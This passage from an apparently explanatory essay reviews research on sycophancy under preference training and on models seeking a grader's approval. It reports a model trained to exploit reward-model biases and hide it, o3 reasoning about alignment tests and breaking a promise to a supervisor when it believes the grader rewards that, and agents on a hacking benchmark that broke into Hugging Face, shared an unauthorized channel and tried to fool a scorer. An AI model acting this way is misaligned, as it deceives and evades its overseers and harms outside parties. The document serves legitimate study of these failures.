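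Most released models also go through a preference stage, as R1 did at the end of its training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how such a stage changes the chance that a model endorses a user's false belief. In one case, which is simple enough to calculate by hand, the software draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Suppose the starting model endorses the false belief in 20% of its answers and N is 4. If the reward model always prefers endorsement, the chosen answer endorses the belief whenever at least one of the four does, which happens with probability

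1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%.

If the reward model always prefers a correction, the chosen answer endorses the belief only when all four answers do, which happens about 0.2% of the time (0.2⁴). If the reward is unrelated to endorsement, the rate stays at 20%.

A checker with a correct reference answer behaves like the reward model that prefers corrections. It has no effect on questions it can't score, so the 20% rate remains there until some other part of training changes it. A later preference stage can then raise or lower the rate, depending on what its raters liked. The flattering GPT-4o update showed how quickly a reward based on users' ratings can raise it, even when the developer has other signals that discourage flattery.

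### A model trained to please a reward model

Could a model learn the general aim of pleasing its judge, rather than a set of habits the judge happened to like? In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and published the model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

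Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model in three stages. First, they trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as biases toward film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and reminders to vote. Next, they sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts and scored each answer by how many of the biases it catered to. They then used DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs, to train the model to prefer the high-scoring answers. They left five biases out of this stage by discarding any example in which one of the five could have applied. In the third stage, they trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

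After the second stage, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more, although no preference pair had rewarded this and it could only have known about the biases from the documents. It had apparently learned something closer to "do what reward models like" than to a list of separate tricks. This aim generalized less well when the researchers replaced the preference pairs with imitation of high-scoring answers, which suggests that learning from preferences teaches it more effectively.

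Sheshadri and colleagues also found one pattern in the model's internal activity that appeared both when it exploited different biases and when it processed documents about them. This is weaker evidence for a single underlying aim, because the pattern also appears when the original Llama model processes text about chemistry and other technical subjects.

The experiment shows that a model can acquire such an aim, but not that ordinary training produces it. The researchers supplied the knowledge, rewarded the model for using it and trained it to hide that knowledge. Their "reward" was a count of biases, not the output of a real reward model. But if a model arrived at RLVR with this aim, a checker would do little about it, because the checker would give a boxed 20,100 the same verdict whether or not a film recommendation followed.

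### From the rater to the grader

Taking the rater away might also lead the policy to seek approval from a different grader. Researchers call anything that scores or oversees a model's output a "grader", including a reward model, a checker or a monitor watching a finished product. A checker has no preferences, but a policy can still choose an answer because it will pass rather than because it is what the user or developer wants.

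In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in an alignment test, and that such thoughts affected how often it misbehaved. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces the habit to the capabilities-focused part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. During that part, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote this rose from 2% to 20.6%, though the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

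A broader behavior, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. Metagaming is reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task as presented. In one scenario, the instructions told the model not to write code, and it reasoned about whether a monitor could see it running some. In others, it speculated about hidden tests or searched its environment for a grader. Metagaming increased even on tasks where the model's reasoning didn't get longer, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase.

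Reasoning about a grader doesn't prove that the grader controls what the model does. A model that pursues the developers' wishes and one that pursues the grader's verdict behave identically as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In the documents for one copy, OpenAI's grader favoured one style of Python code and its leadership favoured the opposite style, and in the documents for the other copy the preferences were swapped. If f is one of the two styles, the gap between the copies is

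gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the leadership doesn't − rate of f when the leadership wants f and the grader doesn't.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers needed the swap because an earlier version with only one party's preferences failed. Models inferred that the other parties shared those preferences.

They applied the method to saved versions of o3 from the same capabilities-focused stage. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training whether the opposing party was OpenAI's leadership, users in general or an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

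The researchers then replaced code style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it:

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
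| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the company's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please, so it can distinguish a disposition to please users from one to please a grader. The gap it measured was 86 points for a version of the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward hack, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, that had learned to hack less thoroughly.

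This is the best evidence that a model's target can move towards the grader during training in which raters don't have a central role. It doesn't show that checkers caused the change. A capabilities-focused run may also include learned verifiers, and the study has no matching run trained on raters' preferences, so the increase could come from long reinforcement learning of any kind. The tests used versions of o3 without safety training, mostly on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims accordingly, and suggest that a model trained on raters may think about rewards most in conversation, while one trained on checkers may do so mainly when writing code. They also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the invented documents favoured the grader.

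### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. They reported the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

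The test, ExploitGym, uses a simple checker. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks found an unauthorized way to exchange messages, and within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.

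The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had never set up. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

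METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

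The main motive was getting access to the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR didn't check these classifications in detail and considers the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want earlier attempts to see how the scorer had treated them. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed that the classifier tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

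Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that other agents could learn something. For example, some planted a script that would report on the scorer after they had submitted their answer, which risked breaking their own grading. This is hard to explain if each agent was interested in the scorer only as the shortest route to its own passing grade on an impossible task. It fits better with a tendency to help the group, which many of them stated in their reasoning, though a researcher also mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings.

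METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how this behaviour arose in training, so the incident can't be attributed to verifiable rewards. The incident does show that agents can be preoccupied with how they will be judged when no rater is involved.

### What such reasoning reveals about motive

A model that writes "the tests probably include negative numbers" in its reasoning may be trying to pass the tests, or may be guessing what a correct program has to handle. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that nobody can tell directly from o3's reasoning why it misbehaved. During the training they studied, talk about graders rose, but misbehaviour showed no significant net change and successful reward hacking stayed very rare. They also found none of the wider misbehaviour that Anthropic had seen in models that learned to cheat in its production environments.

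A drop in voiced reasoning about the grader also doesn't show whether the model has stopped seeking approval. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts late in the capabilities stage to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The rest of the training may have given the model better reasons for behaving well, or taught it not to mention the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which. In another scenario, where a high score would keep the model from being deployed, both metagaming and misbehaviour increased over the same period.

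*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a related post, gives a reason to doubt that the model was simply trying to look good. The model often recognized an alignment test, reasoned about it at length, and took the misaligned action anyway. As capabilities training went on, it increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions. In the LessWrong discussion of the metagaming post, a member of the team said that even on ordinary coding tasks the model's reasoning was often similarly "obsessed" with what the grader might check, and that this left open whether it was reasoning that way as a means to something else.

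A sceptic in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, also on LessWrong, doubts that models pursue a grader's approval as a goal. The sceptic argues that if Anthropic's Claude Opus wanted to satisfy the user, or to make a foolish judge think the user was satisfied, it should change course when shown what that goal requires, and that it almost never does. On this view, Opus is "just obeying an overpowering urge". A reply pointed to the experiment with invented documents. That result is harder to explain as a fixed urge, because the late version of o3 kept or broke the same promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

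Even that experiment doesn't establish why the grader matters to the model. The model might want a good verdict for its own sake, or to avoid changes to some other goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, treats these two motives alike and separates both from reward hacking. A model can skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit without considering the grader, and a model that cares only about the grader can behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

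A model that tries to satisfy a grader also has little reason to flatter a user. Højmark and colleagues describe a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number and saw a stray note suggesting that a grader would reward even ones. It returned 4. On a mathematics question with a checker, the same disposition would lead it to contradict a user who insists on the wrong answer of 20,000. The resistance to users that SYCON-Bench and Feng and colleagues measured could therefore come from concern for the truth or for the grader's verdict. Researchers could use the method with invented documents to separate the two. They would convince one copy of a model that its grader rewards agreeing with users and another copy that its grader rewards correcting them, then compare how each copy answers a mistaken user.
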